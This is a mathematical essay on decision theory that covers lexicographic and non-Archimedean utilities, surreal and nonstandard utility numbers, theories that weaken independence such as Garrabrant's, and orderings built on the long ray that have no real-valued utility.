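With infinitely many outcomes, the number of utility dimensions may be infinite. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) treats the finite-dimensional case and also recovers Hausner's more general theorem. Blume and colleagues explain that an extra axiom keeps the list of utilities finite, and that without it an agent may need infinitely many.

The theorem that covers every case comes from *Ordered vector spaces* (Hausner and Wendel, 1952), which proves it for vector spaces. McCarthy and colleagues extend it to any convex set, including the set of all infinite lotteries. It says that a complete and transitive ordering satisfies independence exactly when each lottery can be given a real-valued score on every criterion in some ordered set, so that scores average under mixing and the first criterion on which two lotteries differ decides between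 them. If the set of criteria is infinite, there might be no first criterion on which two lotteries differ. The theorem guarantees one by requiring that the criteria on which each lottery has a non-zero score be well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a first member.

The proof begins by turning lotteries into gains. Write A − B for what an agent gains by exchanging B for A, and count the gain, along with all its positive multiples, as favourable if A is better. This makes sense only if the same gain never counts as favourable in one exchange and unfavourable in another. Suppose A − B = λ(S − T) for some positive λ, with S better than T. Rearranging the equation gives

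(1/(λ+1))A + (λ/(λ+1))T = (1/(λ+1))B + (λ/(λ+1))S.

If B were at least as good as A, independence would make the right-hand side better than the left, although the two sides are the same lottery. So A is better than B, as it should be.

Next, the proof sorts the favourable gains by order of magnitude. A gain is negligible next to another if an arbitrarily small chance of the larger one outweighs an almost certain chance of the smaller one. Compare life for certain with a gamble that gives death with probability ε and life plus a dollar otherwise. Choosing life secures a chance ε of life instead of death but gives up a chance 1 − ε of the extra dollar. The agent chooses life for every positive ε, so the dollar is negligible next to survival. Gains that are not negligible next to each other belong to the same level. Each level gets a criterion, and real numbers are enough within a level because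 some multiple of each gain exceeds any other gain in it. Combining the levels into one scale is harder, and McCarthy and colleagues rely on structure theorems that go back to Hans Hahn's embedding theorem for ordered groups.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that the levels of the hierarchy can have any order type, including ones with no top level. Suppose there are prizes g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, each infinitely better than the one before. One rule for comparing two finite lotteries over these prizes is to find the highest-numbered prize to which they give different probabilities and prefer the lottery that makes it more likely. This rule satisfies independence, although its hierarchy has no top level. Whether such a hierarchy is possible for infinite lotteries depends on which further axioms one accepts. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, shows that countable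 independence rules it out.

The Hausner–Wendel scale is informative because every entry on it is a linear utility, meaning that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of the lotteries mixed. Without that requirement, lexicographic lists of real numbers can represent an ordering of any set of alternatives, as *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman 1960) showed. A short proof uses the axiom of choice to arrange all the options in a well-ordered sequence, which may be far longer than 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each option x gets a list with a 1 at the place of every option that x is at least as good as, and a 0 everywhere else. If y is better than x, then y's list has a 1 wherever x's does, and also at y's own place, where x's list has a 0. So y's list has the larger entry at the first place where the two differ. This proof uses nothing about lotteries or independence, and the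 lists it produces record the ranking without explaining it.

### What the lists leave undetermined

A linear representation with real values is unique up to scale and zero point. In a lexicographic list of utilities, only the first, u₁, is unique in this sense. We can add any multiple of u₁ to the second utility, u₂, without changing the ranking, because u₂ matters only when two lotteries have the same u₁, and in that case we add the same amount to both.

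Blume and colleagues take from Chipman the example of an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. Their first utility, u₁, is 0 for ruin and 1 for every other outcome. Their second, u₂, is −1 for ruin and the level of wealth for every other outcome. The −1 could be any number, because u₂ compares only lotteries with the same probability of ruin. Changing it to −1,000,000 would lower the expected value of u₂ by the same amount for all the lotteries being compared. No level of wealth is equivalent to ruin for this investor, and it would be a mistake to infer one from the utilities.

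The top utility is also the easiest to measure. The mixing procedure from the previous section still works if we look for the cut-off at which mixtures switch from worse to better, even if no mixture ties there. Mixtures of life plus a dollar with death are worse than life unless the probability of death is zero, so the procedure assigns life and life plus a dollar the same u₁. To measure u₂, we must hold survival fixed. If life plus a sandwich ties with an even chance of life or life plus a dollar, the sandwich is worth half as much as the dollar. An experimenter who can control survival probabilities only to six decimal places can't run this test, since a difference in the seventh place would decide the agent's choice.

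Ranking criteria in strict order of priority can also lead to unappealing choices. Blume and colleagues mention another of Chipman's models, in which a person maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth and uses expected utility to break ties. Chipman offered it to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance. But if the target is $1,000, this person prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, to $999 for certain. Dropping the Archimedean axiom permits a refusal to trade off the first criterion, whatever that criterion is. The refusal seems wise when the criterion is survival, but rather foolish when it is an arbitrary sum of money.

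### Infinite and infinitesimal numbers

Some theorists would rather keep a single number for each lottery and enlarge the number system to include infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No positive real number is that small.

The previous section approximated lexicographic choices by maximising the expected value of u₁ + εu₂ for a small real ε, but no single real ε worked for all lotteries. An infinitesimal ε works for all of them, because any real advantage on u₁ exceeds ε times any real disadvantage on u₂, and when two lotteries tie on u₁, the one with the higher u₂ is preferred. In the example, the utility of a lottery is s + εm.

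Numbers of the form a + bε, with a and b real, are ordered first by a and then by b, so for two levels of priority they contain the same information as the lexicographic pairs (a, b). *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* treats ordered lists and enlarged number systems as the two standard ranges for utilities that violate the Archimedean axiom. The enlarged system adds multiplication and division, so one can divide the utility of a dollar by the utility of survival to find what infinitesimal probability of survival is worth a dollar. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the agent faces infinitesimal probabilities.

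Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* assumes that rational preference might need more than real numbers. The surreal numbers, which John Conway discovered, are built in stages. Each new number goes between two sets of earlier ones, with smaller numbers on its left and larger numbers on its right. The number with nothing on either side is 0, and the number with 0 on its left and nothing on its right is 1. The number with all the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... on its left and nothing on its right is the infinite number ω, and the number with 0 on its left and 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... on its right is 1/ω. The familiar rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing apply to all these numbers, so ω − 1 is less than ω, and ω/2 is less than both.

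Treating infinite utility as ∞ can make two lotteries tie when one is clearly better. Suppose one coin toss yields infinite utility on heads and nothing on tails, and another yields infinite utility on heads and 10,000 on tails. Both have expected utility ∞, but the second is better, and a tie would violate independence. With ω in place of ∞, the first is worth 0.5ω and the second 0.5ω + 5,000.

Chen and Rubio's version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem changes two axioms. Independence must hold for mixtures with surreal weights as well as real ones. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C, possibly with surreal weights. Suppose death has utility 0, life ω, and life plus a dollar ω + 1. The agent is then indifferent between life and a gamble that gives death with probability 1/(ω + 1) and life plus a dollar otherwise.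 For a dollar, the agent rejects any positive real probability of death but accepts any infinitesimal probability below 1/(ω + 1).

So the theorem keeps the Archimedean idea that an agent will risk any loss for any gain if the risk is small enough, but it allows that risk to be infinitesimal. An agent who refuses even infinitesimal risks has no utility of this kind, as Chen and Rubio admit in a footnote. Their example is Theresa, who gives probability 0.6 to Odin and 0.4 to Ra, each of whom offers his followers an afterlife worth ω. Her utility is linear in money, but no sum will persuade her to follow Ra, because the difference of 0.2ω is greater than any real number. If the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to 1/ω², however, the difference is worth only 1/ω, and a single dollar is enough to persuade her. If she would still refuse, surreal utilities can't represent her preferences.

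A related difficulty is that an agent's preferences may not determine which infinite utilities to use. For lotteries with real probabilities, giving life ω² and life plus a dollar ω² + 1 yields the same ranking as ω and ω + 1. The new utilities are not a rescaling of the old ones, because multiplying by ω would make the dollar worth ω instead of 1. Preferences over infinitesimal risks would decide between the two assignments, since they differ on how large a risk to life a dollar would justify. Without such preferences, nothing in the agent's choices favours one infinite number over another. Chen and Rubio warn against taking the particular numbers too seriously, noting that if an apple has utility 1 and salvation ω, one could equally use ω for the apple and ω² for salvation. Their example is a rescaling, however, so it doesn't settle the harder case of assignments that are not.

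So far, surreal utilities also offer little help with infinite lotteries. Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states and leave infinite sums to later work. The usual definition of an infinite sum fails for surreal numbers even when the terms are ordinary fractions. In the real numbers, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... equals 1 because 1 is the smallest number that no partial sum exceeds. But in the surreal numbers, no partial sum exceeds 1 − 1/ω either, and 1 − 1/ω is smaller than 1. Calculating the expected utility of an infinite lottery therefore requires a new definition of an infinite sum.

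*When No Price Is Right*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, takes a different approach. It uses nonstandard (hyperreal) numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities as well as the reals. The agent says only which exchanges it would accept, and all the arithmetic in those exchanges uses real numbers. The theorist then uses nonstandard numbers to represent the agent's preferences, so the agent never has to consider infinite or infinitesimal quantities, including infinitesimal probabilities. I think this is the more natural way to use an enlarged number system.

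The options in their theory are payoffs that depend on the state of the world. A payoff has a fair price if the agent is indifferent between it and some fixed sum. A payoff may have no fair price because it is worth more than every real number, or because the agent strictly prefers one payoff to another although the difference is worth less than any positive real number. Their representation gives such payoffs nonstandard values, and the value of two payoffs together is the sum of their values.

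An agent whose values add must prefer some payoffs to others that are identical as lotteries, as an example adapted from one by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane shows. Let n be the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads for the first time. Payoff W is 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so it pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Two other payoffs also depend on a second fair coin. Payoff X is $1 if this coin lands heads and 2ⁿ dollars if it lands tails, and payoff Y is the reverse. X and Y each pay the same amounts as W with the same probabilities. But X and Y together always pay 2ⁿ + 1 dollars, which is a dollar more than twice W. If all three had the same value v, then 2v would equal 2v + 1, and no nonstandard number satisfies that equation. The agent must therefore prefer some of the three payoffs to others.

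Anyone who ranks lotteries by their probabilities alone must give up the rule that the values of payoffs add in such cases. Nonstandard numbers can still serve as utilities for lotteries, but the theory of payoffs has to change.

Schervish and colleagues call nonstandard utility a strict generalisation of lexicographic preference, citing examples by Joseph Halpern. This is consistent with the Hausner–Wendel theorem that every complete ordering satisfying independence has a lexicographic representation, because the two use different definitions of "lexicographic". Schervish and colleagues define lexicographic preferences by a well-ordered list of probability assignments, whereas Hausner and Wendel allow hierarchies of criteria with no top.

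One drawback of nonstandard numbers is that their usual construction depends on the axiom of choice, but we can represent simple lexicographic orderings without it. Rizza describes a large family of simple utility functions for the lexicographic ordering of pairs of real numbers, extends them to longer lists, and obtains almost all of these results without the axiom. The utility s + εm, for example, uses only numbers of the form a + bε, whose order we can define directly.

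### Does the second criterion ever matter?

A critic can accept all this and still object that a lexicographic agent would hardly ever use its second criterion, because nearly everything one does affects the risk of death a little. Walking to the shop for a dollar's discount means crossing a road, and even the colour of one's socks might affect how soon a driver notices. If two options' survival probabilities differ only in the twentieth decimal place, the agent must choose the safer option and ignore the dollar. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* argues similarly that an agent that can't yet tell which option is better on the first criterion should "keep thinking" instead of moving on to the second.

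I find this objection convincing as a description of people, since hardly anyone spends an afternoon working out which socks are safer. The post makes an exception for choices with a strict time limit, such as bidding in one of two online sock auctions that are about to close. If time runs out before the agent can find any difference in its chance of immortality, it may choose by colour. This exception is real but narrow, and it concerns what the agent can find out more than what it prefers.

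An agent that ranks options first by risk of death and then by money has to count every difference in risk, however small, to keep its preferences transitive. Ignoring small differences would give money more influence, but it can make the preferences circular. Suppose the agent treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than one in a million, and then goes by money. Option A carries no risk and pays nothing, B carries a risk of 0.6 in a million and pays $1, and C carries a risk of 1.2 in a million and pays $2. The agent prefers B to A and C to B, each time for the extra dollar. But the risks of A and C differ by more than one in a million, so it prefers A to C. Because these preferences form a cycle, neither a real-valued utility nor a lexicographic list of numbers can represent them.

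Although ties are rare, real-valued utility still can't represent the preferences of the agent in the example. A real number could represent the first criterion alone, but then life and life plus a dollar would tie, and an agent guided by that number might turn down a free dollar. The agent in the example prefers the extra dollar at every survival probability. The proof that its preferences have no order representation needs only one such preference at each probability, and the agent has these preferences even if it never gets to act on them.

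## The view that independence should be weakened, and an ordering with no utility function

A lexicographic agent satisfies independence and violates the Archimedean axiom. Theorists who would weaken independence usually keep some form of continuity, and most of the agents they describe have real-valued utilities. But the weaker axioms don't guarantee a real-valued utility. With enough outcomes, an ordering can satisfy both betweenness and mixture continuity and still be too long for any real-valued function to represent.

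### Fairness between two people

Garrabrant rejects independence because he thinks an agent can reasonably prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes. He models the agent as a group of parties, each with a utility function that runs from 0 to 1. The value of a lottery is the geometric mean of the parties' expected utilities. With two parties of equal weight, this ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities.

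Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to settle. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Suppose Atlanta is worth 1 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, while Boston is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.4 to Bob. (These numbers are not Garrabrant's.) Multiplying the two values for each city gives 0.1 for Atlanta and 0.2 for Boston, so they choose Boston.

Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which is worth 1 to him and 0.5 to Alice. They will go if he gets it, but must agree on a fallback if he doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.82, for a product of 0.492. With Boston, the figures are 0.5 and 0.88, for a product of 0.44, so they choose Atlanta. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence. Bob already gains so much from the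 chance of California that it seems fair to choose the fallback Alice prefers.

The couple may also prefer to randomise. Without the California job, a 5/6 chance of Boston and a 1/6 chance of Atlanta gives Alice 0.583 and Bob 0.35. The product, 0.204, is slightly higher than for either city alone. The parent who would rather toss a coin for the car than give it to one child has the same kind of preference.

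The usual objection is that someone could take money from such a couple through a series of trades. They first agree on Atlanta as the fallback. Then they learn that Bob didn't get the job, which leaves only Atlanta and Boston. They prefer Boston in a straight choice between the two, so it seems they should pay a penny to switch. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. Bob got much of what he wanted in the cases where he got the job, and the couple stick to their policy when he doesn't. Even if the offer fell through before they had discussed a fallback, they could ask what they would have agreed to in advance and do that.

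On this reply, the couple keeps the penny, but their choice between two cities depends on a job that Bob didn't get. That seems reasonable for spouses who care about fairness. Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for the competing preferences of a single person, which is harder to accept. Alice has a grievance if Bob always gets his way, but it isn't obvious that a person does anything unfair by always favoring their taste for travel over their taste for comfort.

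### Theories based on betweenness

Other theorists weakened independence to accommodate Allais's example and others like it. According to Fishburn, they want to keep what expected utility implies about risk-taking while allowing preferences that violate the theory but seem reasonable to many people. Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, compares theories of this kind by Chew, Dekel and Fishburn. In each theory, the lotteries that tie with a given lottery form a flat surface, which is a straight line in the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes. Independence would also make these lines parallel, but betweenness lets them fan out.

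Chew's theory, weighted linear utility, gives each outcome a weight w as well as a value v. The value of a lottery is the average of v, with each outcome's probability multiplied by its weight:

V = (sum of p(x)w(x)v(x)) / (sum of p(x)w(x)).

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. The fraction used earlier to show that betweenness does not imply independence also has this form, with weights of 1, 1 and 3.

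Unequal weights can reproduce the choices in Allais's example. Suppose $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have values 0, 0.85 and 1, and $0 has weight 3 while the other two sums have weight 1. The certain $500,000 is worth 0.85. The lottery with a 1% chance of nothing is worth (0.1 + 0.89 × 0.85)/(0.99 + 0.03), or about 0.840, so the agent takes the certain money. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $500,000 is worth about 0.034 and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 about 0.036, so the agent chooses the larger prize. The extra weight on $0 matters much more when the alternative is a certain gain than when both lotteries will probably pay nothing.

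Dekel's theory is more general and defines a lottery's value implicitly, by an equation with the value on both sides. Suppose an agent dislikes disappointment, so that a shortfall below the lottery's value counts twice as much as an equal gain above it. If utility is measured in dollars, the value v of an even chance of $100 or nothing must satisfy (100 − v)/2 = v, so v is about $33.33. One way to find v is to score each outcome by its utility minus a trial value, halve the positive scores, and adjust the trial value until the average score is zero. Expected utility theory uses the same scores without the halving.

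Fishburn's theory scores pairs of lotteries instead. A function φ(A, B) is positive when A is better than B, and it changes sign when A and B are swapped. If either lottery is a mixture, the function's value is the weighted average of its values for the lotteries being mixed. These conditions allow A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. According to Nakamura, Fishburn found that requiring ties to be transitive turns this theory into Chew's. Nakamura shows that excluding cycles of three lotteries does the same, unless some lottery ties with every other.

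These theories describe people better than expected utility does, but people violate betweenness too. Camerer and Ho, in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, report that experimental violations are widespread and that intransitive preferences do not explain them. The violations are less systematic when the experimenter presents a mixture in two stages, which suggests that some of them come from how people combine probabilities. Garrabrant considers betweenness too strict as a standard of rationality, because it forbids Alice and Bob from preferring a randomised choice between the two cities to either city for certain.

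### Garrabrant's weaker axioms

Garrabrant asked what kind of utility function would follow from axioms that allow such preferences. He assumed finitely many outcomes and five conditions:

- A1: The ordering is complete.
- A2: The ordering is transitive.
- A3: If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture pA + (1 − p)C ties with B.
- A4: If A is at least as good as B, then every mixture pA + (1 − p)B is at least as good as B.
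- A5: If p is positive and B is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)B, then B is at least as good as A.

Given A1, the last condition means that if A is better than B, then any mixture of the two with positive weight on A is better than B. Betweenness implies both A4 and A5, but these only limit how bad a mixture can be, so a mixture can still be better than both of its parts.

Garrabrant hoped to derive a concave utility, one that gives a mixture at least the weighted average of the values of its parts. He found a counterexample with two outcomes. Let x be the probability of the first outcome, and rank lotteries by

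u(x) = 1/2 − (x − 1/3)³(x − 2/3).

This function rises until x = 7/12 and then falls, and the ordering satisfies all five axioms. The function equals 1/2 at both x = 1/3 and x = 2/3, but its slope is zero at 1/3 and negative at 2/3. A concave function can't be flat at 1/3 and then rise to a peak, so any concave replacement would have to stretch the values just above 1/2 by a factor that grows without limit as they approach 1/2. The same stretching would make the replacement infinitely steep at 2/3, which is impossible for a concave function except at the ends of its domain.

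In reply to Garrabrant, one respondent proved the weaker result that A1 to A4 guarantee a real-valued utility that is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture never has a lower value than both of its parts. By A4, no mixture is worse than all of its outcomes, so getting some single outcome for certain is a worst lottery, W.

Finding a best lottery takes more work. Because there are finitely many outcomes, there is a lottery T such that, for every lottery A, some lotteries at least as good as A lie arbitrarily close to T. Suppose T were worse than some A. If A is not itself a best lottery, choose A′ better than A and a sequence of lotteries at least as good as A′ that approaches T. By A4, their mixtures are also at least as good as A′, and the proof shows that these mixtures include a line segment leading up to T. By A3, some lottery on the segment must tie with A, which is impossible because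 T is worse than A and every other lottery on the segment is better. So either T or some such A is a best lottery.

Mixtures of W and the best lottery never get worse as the weight on the best lottery increases, because a mixture worse than an earlier one would be a mixture of two lotteries better than itself, contrary to A4. By A3, every other lottery ties with at least one of these mixtures. Its utility is the weight on the best lottery in that mixture, or in the midpoint of the stretch if it ties with a whole stretch of them.

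This proof does not need the mixture continuity that Inoue assumes, but it does need A4 and finitely many outcomes. The respondent warned that "long-line phenomena" can occur for other convex sets, and stated without proof a theorem whose utilities lie on a line longer than the real line. No one in the discussion gave an ordering that needs such a line.

Fishburn had shown decades earlier that such orderings exist. Nakamura explains that an ordering satisfying betweenness and a condition like A3 has a real-valued utility that is continuous and increasing from the worse lottery to the better one in every mixture exactly when the ordering is countably bounded. Nakamura credits Fishburn's *Utility functions on ordered convex sets* (1983) with showing that countable boundedness cannot be dropped. Fishburn devotes a section of *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (1988) to why the condition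 is needed. The construction below gives a concrete ordering of this kind that includes infinite lotteries.

### The first uncountable ordinal and the long ray

The ordinals begin with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinal ω comes after all of these, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω + ω comes after all of those. The ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of ordinals has a first member. An ordinal is countable if it has countably many predecessors, and the first uncountable ordinal, ω₁, is the set of all countable ordinals.

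This set is uncountable. Otherwise, the first ordinal after all the countable ones would have only countably many predecessors, so it would be countable and would come before itself. We also need every countable list of countable ordinals to have a countable least upper bound. It does, because the predecessors of the ordinals on the list form a countable union of countable sets, which is countable.

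Real numbers can represent the order of the ordinals up to any countable ordinal. For example, we can put each whole number n at 1 − 1/2ⁿ, ω at 1, and ω + n at 2 − 1/2ⁿ. But they cannot represent the order of ω₁. A function g that did so would produce a separate interval between g(x) and g(x + 1) for every countable ordinal x, and the real line cannot contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

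Garrabrant uses an ordering of this sort to show that A1, A2 and A3 are not enough, even with two outcomes. He groups together lotteries whose probabilities of the first outcome differ by a rational number, then well-orders the groups. Lotteries in the same group are equally good, and those in later groups are better. Every interval of probabilities contains a member of each group, so A3 holds. But there are uncountably many groups, so the ordering contains a copy of ω₁ and no real-valued utility can represent it. This ordering violates mixture continuity because it jumps as the probabilities change. To get one that satisfies mixture continuity, we need to fill the gaps between the ordinals.

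The long ray does this by placing a copy of the interval from 0 to 1 between each countable ordinal x and its successor x + 1. Its points have the form x + r, where x is a countable ordinal and r is a real number with 0 ≤ r < 1. The ray begins with the non-negative real numbers and continues with ω, ω + 0.5, ω + 1 and so on.

The whole ray cannot be mapped into the real line with its order preserved, because it contains ω₁. But for any countable ordinal x above 0, the segment from 0 to x has the same order structure as the interval from 0 to 1. The segment consists of countably many unit pieces, one for each ordinal before x. We can shrink the pieces to positive lengths that sum to 1, then send each point to the total length of everything before it. This gives an increasing function from the segment to the interval that takes every value from 0 to 1.

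Call the function f_x. For x = 1, let f_1(t) = t. For every x from 2 up, give the first piece a length of 1/2 and let the other pieces share the remaining 1/2. So f_x(t) = t/2 for t up to 1, whatever x is. For x = 3, we can give the remaining two pieces lengths of 1/4 each, so that f_3(t) = (t + 1)/4 for t from 1 to 3. (Choosing lengths for every countable ordinal at once uses the axiom of choice.)

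### An ordering with no real-valued utility

Suppose there is one outcome for each countable ordinal. The agent ranks lotteries by a value on the long ray, and getting outcome x for certain has value x. As in the disappointment example, the value of a lottery is the level at which its average score is zero.

At a level t above 0, outcome x scores

- 1/f_x(t) − 1 if t is below x;
- 0 if t = x;
- −r if t = x + r, with r between 0 and 1;
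- −1 if t is x + 1 or higher.

Outcome 0 has no positive levels below it, so its score falls from just under 0 to −1 as t rises to 1, and then stays at −1. The value of a lottery is the level at which its average score is zero. The one exception is the lottery that gives outcome 0 for certain, which has a negative score at every positive level and is assigned the value 0.

Consider a lottery that yields x with probability p and 0 otherwise, where x is at least 2 and p is at least 1/2. At levels t from 1 to x, its average score is p(1/f_x(t) − 1) − (1 − p), which is zero when f_x(t) = p. So in this ordering, f_x(t) is the chance of x that makes the lottery exactly as good as t. If the pieces before ω have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then a 3/4 chance of ω has value 2 and a 7/8 chance has value 3. As the chance approaches 1, the value passes through all the whole numbers and approaches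 ω.

#### Why every lottery has exactly one value

An infinite lottery has a value only if its average score exists. Every score is at least −1. Scores are at most 2/t − 1 at levels t up to 1, and at most 1 at higher levels. The functions f_x start out alike so that these bounds hold for every outcome at once. The average score is therefore a convergent sum, and it varies continuously with t because each outcome's score does.

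For any lottery other than 0 for certain, let s be the least upper bound of the outcomes to which it gives positive probability. There are countably many of these outcomes, so s is a countable ordinal and a point on the long ray. The average score is positive at levels t close to 0, because some outcome above 0 has positive probability and its score grows without limit as t approaches 0, while outcome 0 subtracts at most 1. At level s, no possible outcome has a positive score, so the average is zero or negative. The average is therefore zero at some level up to s.

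The average score can be zero at only one level, because it falls strictly up to s and stays below zero afterwards. No outcome's score rises as the level goes up. For any two levels no higher than s, some possible outcome lies above the lower one, since otherwise that level would be an upper bound smaller than s. This outcome's score is strictly smaller at the higher level, so the average is too. Beyond s, every possible outcome has a negative score, so the average is negative. If the least possible outcome is above 0, all the scores at the level equal to that outcome are zero or positive, so the lottery's value lies between its least outcome and s.

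This gives a test for comparing any lottery with any positive level t. The lottery's value is above t if its average score at t is positive, equal to t if the average is zero, and below t if it is negative. The test also works for the lottery that gives 0 for certain.

#### Betweenness and continuity

The ordering satisfies betweenness. At a fixed level, the average score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Suppose A is better than B, with values a > b > 0. At level b, B's average score is zero and A's is positive, so any proper mixture of the two has a positive score and is better than B. At level a, A's average score is zero and B's is negative, so the mixture is worse than A. If A and B have the same positive value, both score zero at that level, and so does every mixture of them. The only lottery with value 0 is outcome 0 for certain, and mixing it with any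 other lottery raises the value above 0.

The same argument covers mixtures of countably many lotteries. Suppose each of A₁, A₂, A₃, … is at least as good as B, and one with positive weight is better. At level b, none of their average scores is negative and that one's is positive, so the mixture's score is positive and the mixture is better than B. The limits on the scores make the total the same whether we first average within each Aₙ or add up the outcomes directly. If each is at most as good as B and one with positive weight is worse, the mixture is worse than B, and if they all tie with B, so does the mixture.

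For mixture continuity, let B again have a positive value b. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as B exactly when p times A's score at b, plus (1 − p) times C's score at b, is at least zero. This sum is linear in p, so the qualifying values of p form a closed, possibly empty interval. The same holds for the values at which the mixture is at most as good as B. If B is outcome 0 for certain, every mixture is at least as good as B, and a mixture is at most as good as B only if it also yields 0 for certain. That happens for no value of p, for one endpoint only, or for all values.

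So the ordering is complete, transitive and mixture continuous, and it satisfies betweenness even for countably many lotteries. But it ranks the sure outcomes 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1, … in the order of the countable ordinals. It therefore has no order representation, because real numbers cannot be assigned to all these outcomes in that order. The ordering is also not countably bounded. The values of any countable list of lotteries lie below some countable ordinal, and getting that ordinal for certain is better than every lottery on the list.

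#### Where independence fails

Independence already fails among small whole numbers. At level 1, outcome 3 scores 1/f_3(1) − 1 = 1 and outcome 0 scores −1, so outcome 1 ties with an even chance of 3 or 0. At level 2, outcome 3 scores 1/3 and outcome 0 scores −1, so outcome 2 ties with a lottery that yields 3 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise.

If independence held, we could take an even chance of 1 or 3 and replace outcome 1 with an even chance of 3 or 0 without making the lottery better or worse. This would give a 3/4 chance of 3 and a 1/4 chance of 0, which ties with 2. But at a level t between 1 and 2, outcome 1 scores 1 − t and outcome 3 scores 4/(t + 1) − 1. The average is zero when t² + t − 4 = 0, so the original lottery's value is (√17 − 1)/2, or about 1.56, and the agent strictly prefers outcome 2 to it, contrary to independence.

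The ordering also has a less attractive feature. Every outcome from 2 up scores 1 at level 1, so a lottery with a 50% chance of any one of them and a 50% chance of 0 ties with outcome 1. The agent is therefore indifferent among these lotteries, even though it prefers 3 to 2 and ω to both. Betweenness allows this because each lottery still ranks between its two outcomes. Someone who defends betweenness as a complete account of rational preference over mixtures would have to accept such an agent as rational.

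### Continuous orderings of other spaces

Long orderings of this kind are common outside the theory of lotteries. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its points, and it is separable if some countable subset has members as close as we like to every point. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2009), in *Existence, continuity and utility representation of strictly monotonic preferences*, cite a 1995 theorem of Estévez and Hervés that every non-separable metric space has a continuous ordering with no utility function. An ordering is continuous if each strict preference survives any small enough change in the options. Herden and Pallack (2000), in *Useful topologies and separable systems*, generalise the theorem with a proof that uses the long ray.

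We want uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. For each n, we choose a set of points that are at least 1/n apart, such that adding any other point would break this condition. If all these sets were countable, their union would be a countable set with members as close as we like to every point, so the space would be separable, which it is not. So for some distance d, there are uncountably many points at least d apart, and we can label some of them with the countable ordinals.

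We place a ball of radius d/3 around each labelled point. The centre of the ball for x has the value x on the long ray, and the value decreases continuously to 0 at the edge of the ball. Every point outside the balls has value 0. The balls are far enough apart that a small neighbourhood of any point meets at most one of them, so the ordering by value is continuous. The centres form a copy of ω₁, so again no real-valued utility represents the ordering.

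We can apply this to lotteries by measuring the distance between two of them as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Any two sure outcomes are then at distance 2, so the lotteries over uncountably many outcomes form a non-separable space. But the theorem's ordering makes little sense as a ranking of lotteries. With balls of radius 2/3 around the sure outcomes, an even chance of two outcomes is at distance 1 from each of them and lies outside every ball. It therefore ties with the worst lotteries, even if both outcomes are excellent, so A4 fails. The long-ray ordering is also continuous in this distance, because a small change in the probabilities changes the average score at any given level only slightly, but unlike the theorem's ordering, it satisfies betweenness.

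Other plausible conditions can conflict with continuity. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro consider an agent who has preferences over bundles of uncountably many goods and always prefers more of any good. If the goods are put in some order, then for each good k, the agent prefers the bundle with one unit of every good up to and including k to the bundle with one unit of every good before k. A utility function would therefore need a separate interval of real numbers for each good, which is impossible because there are uncountably many goods. But if the preferences were continuous, Monteiro's earlier theorem would give a utility function for all the bundles between nothing and one unit of everything, since these include a worst and a best bundle. The agent's preferences therefore cannot be continuous.

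With countably many outcomes, however, every continuous ordering of the lotteries has a real-valued utility. This follows from a theorem of Debreu, which applies because the space of lotteries is separable. The finite lotteries whose probabilities are rational numbers form a countable set, and they come arbitrarily close to every infinite lottery. An ordering of these lotteries with no utility would therefore have to be discontinuous in this distance, even if it were mixture continuous.

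## Whether utilities for finite lotteries settle infinite ones

An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms maximises expected utility when it chooses between finite lotteries, but the same utilities don't determine its choices between infinite lotteries. The most plausible axiom that would make them do so also limits how good or bad an outcome can be.

### Agents that agree about every finite lottery

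Alex Mennen's LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* describes an agent that satisfies all the axioms on infinite lotteries but doesn't maximise expected utility. Unlike the earlier ordering by the constant c, this agent's ordering covers all infinite lotteries over the outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on.

The construction treats a lottery as a vector, here a list of its probabilities, which we can add to other lists and multiply by constants. A Hamel basis is a set of vectors such that every vector is a combination of finitely many members, in exactly one way. In ordinary space, the unit arrows along the three axes form a Hamel basis. The axiom of choice guarantees that every vector space has a Hamel basis, and that the basis can include any vectors we like, as long as none of them is a finite combination of the others.

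We start the basis with the sure outcomes. Let L be the coin-tossing lottery, which yields xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Infinitely many of its probabilities are positive, so L is not a finite combination of sure outcomes and can also go into the basis. We then add vectors until the basis is complete.

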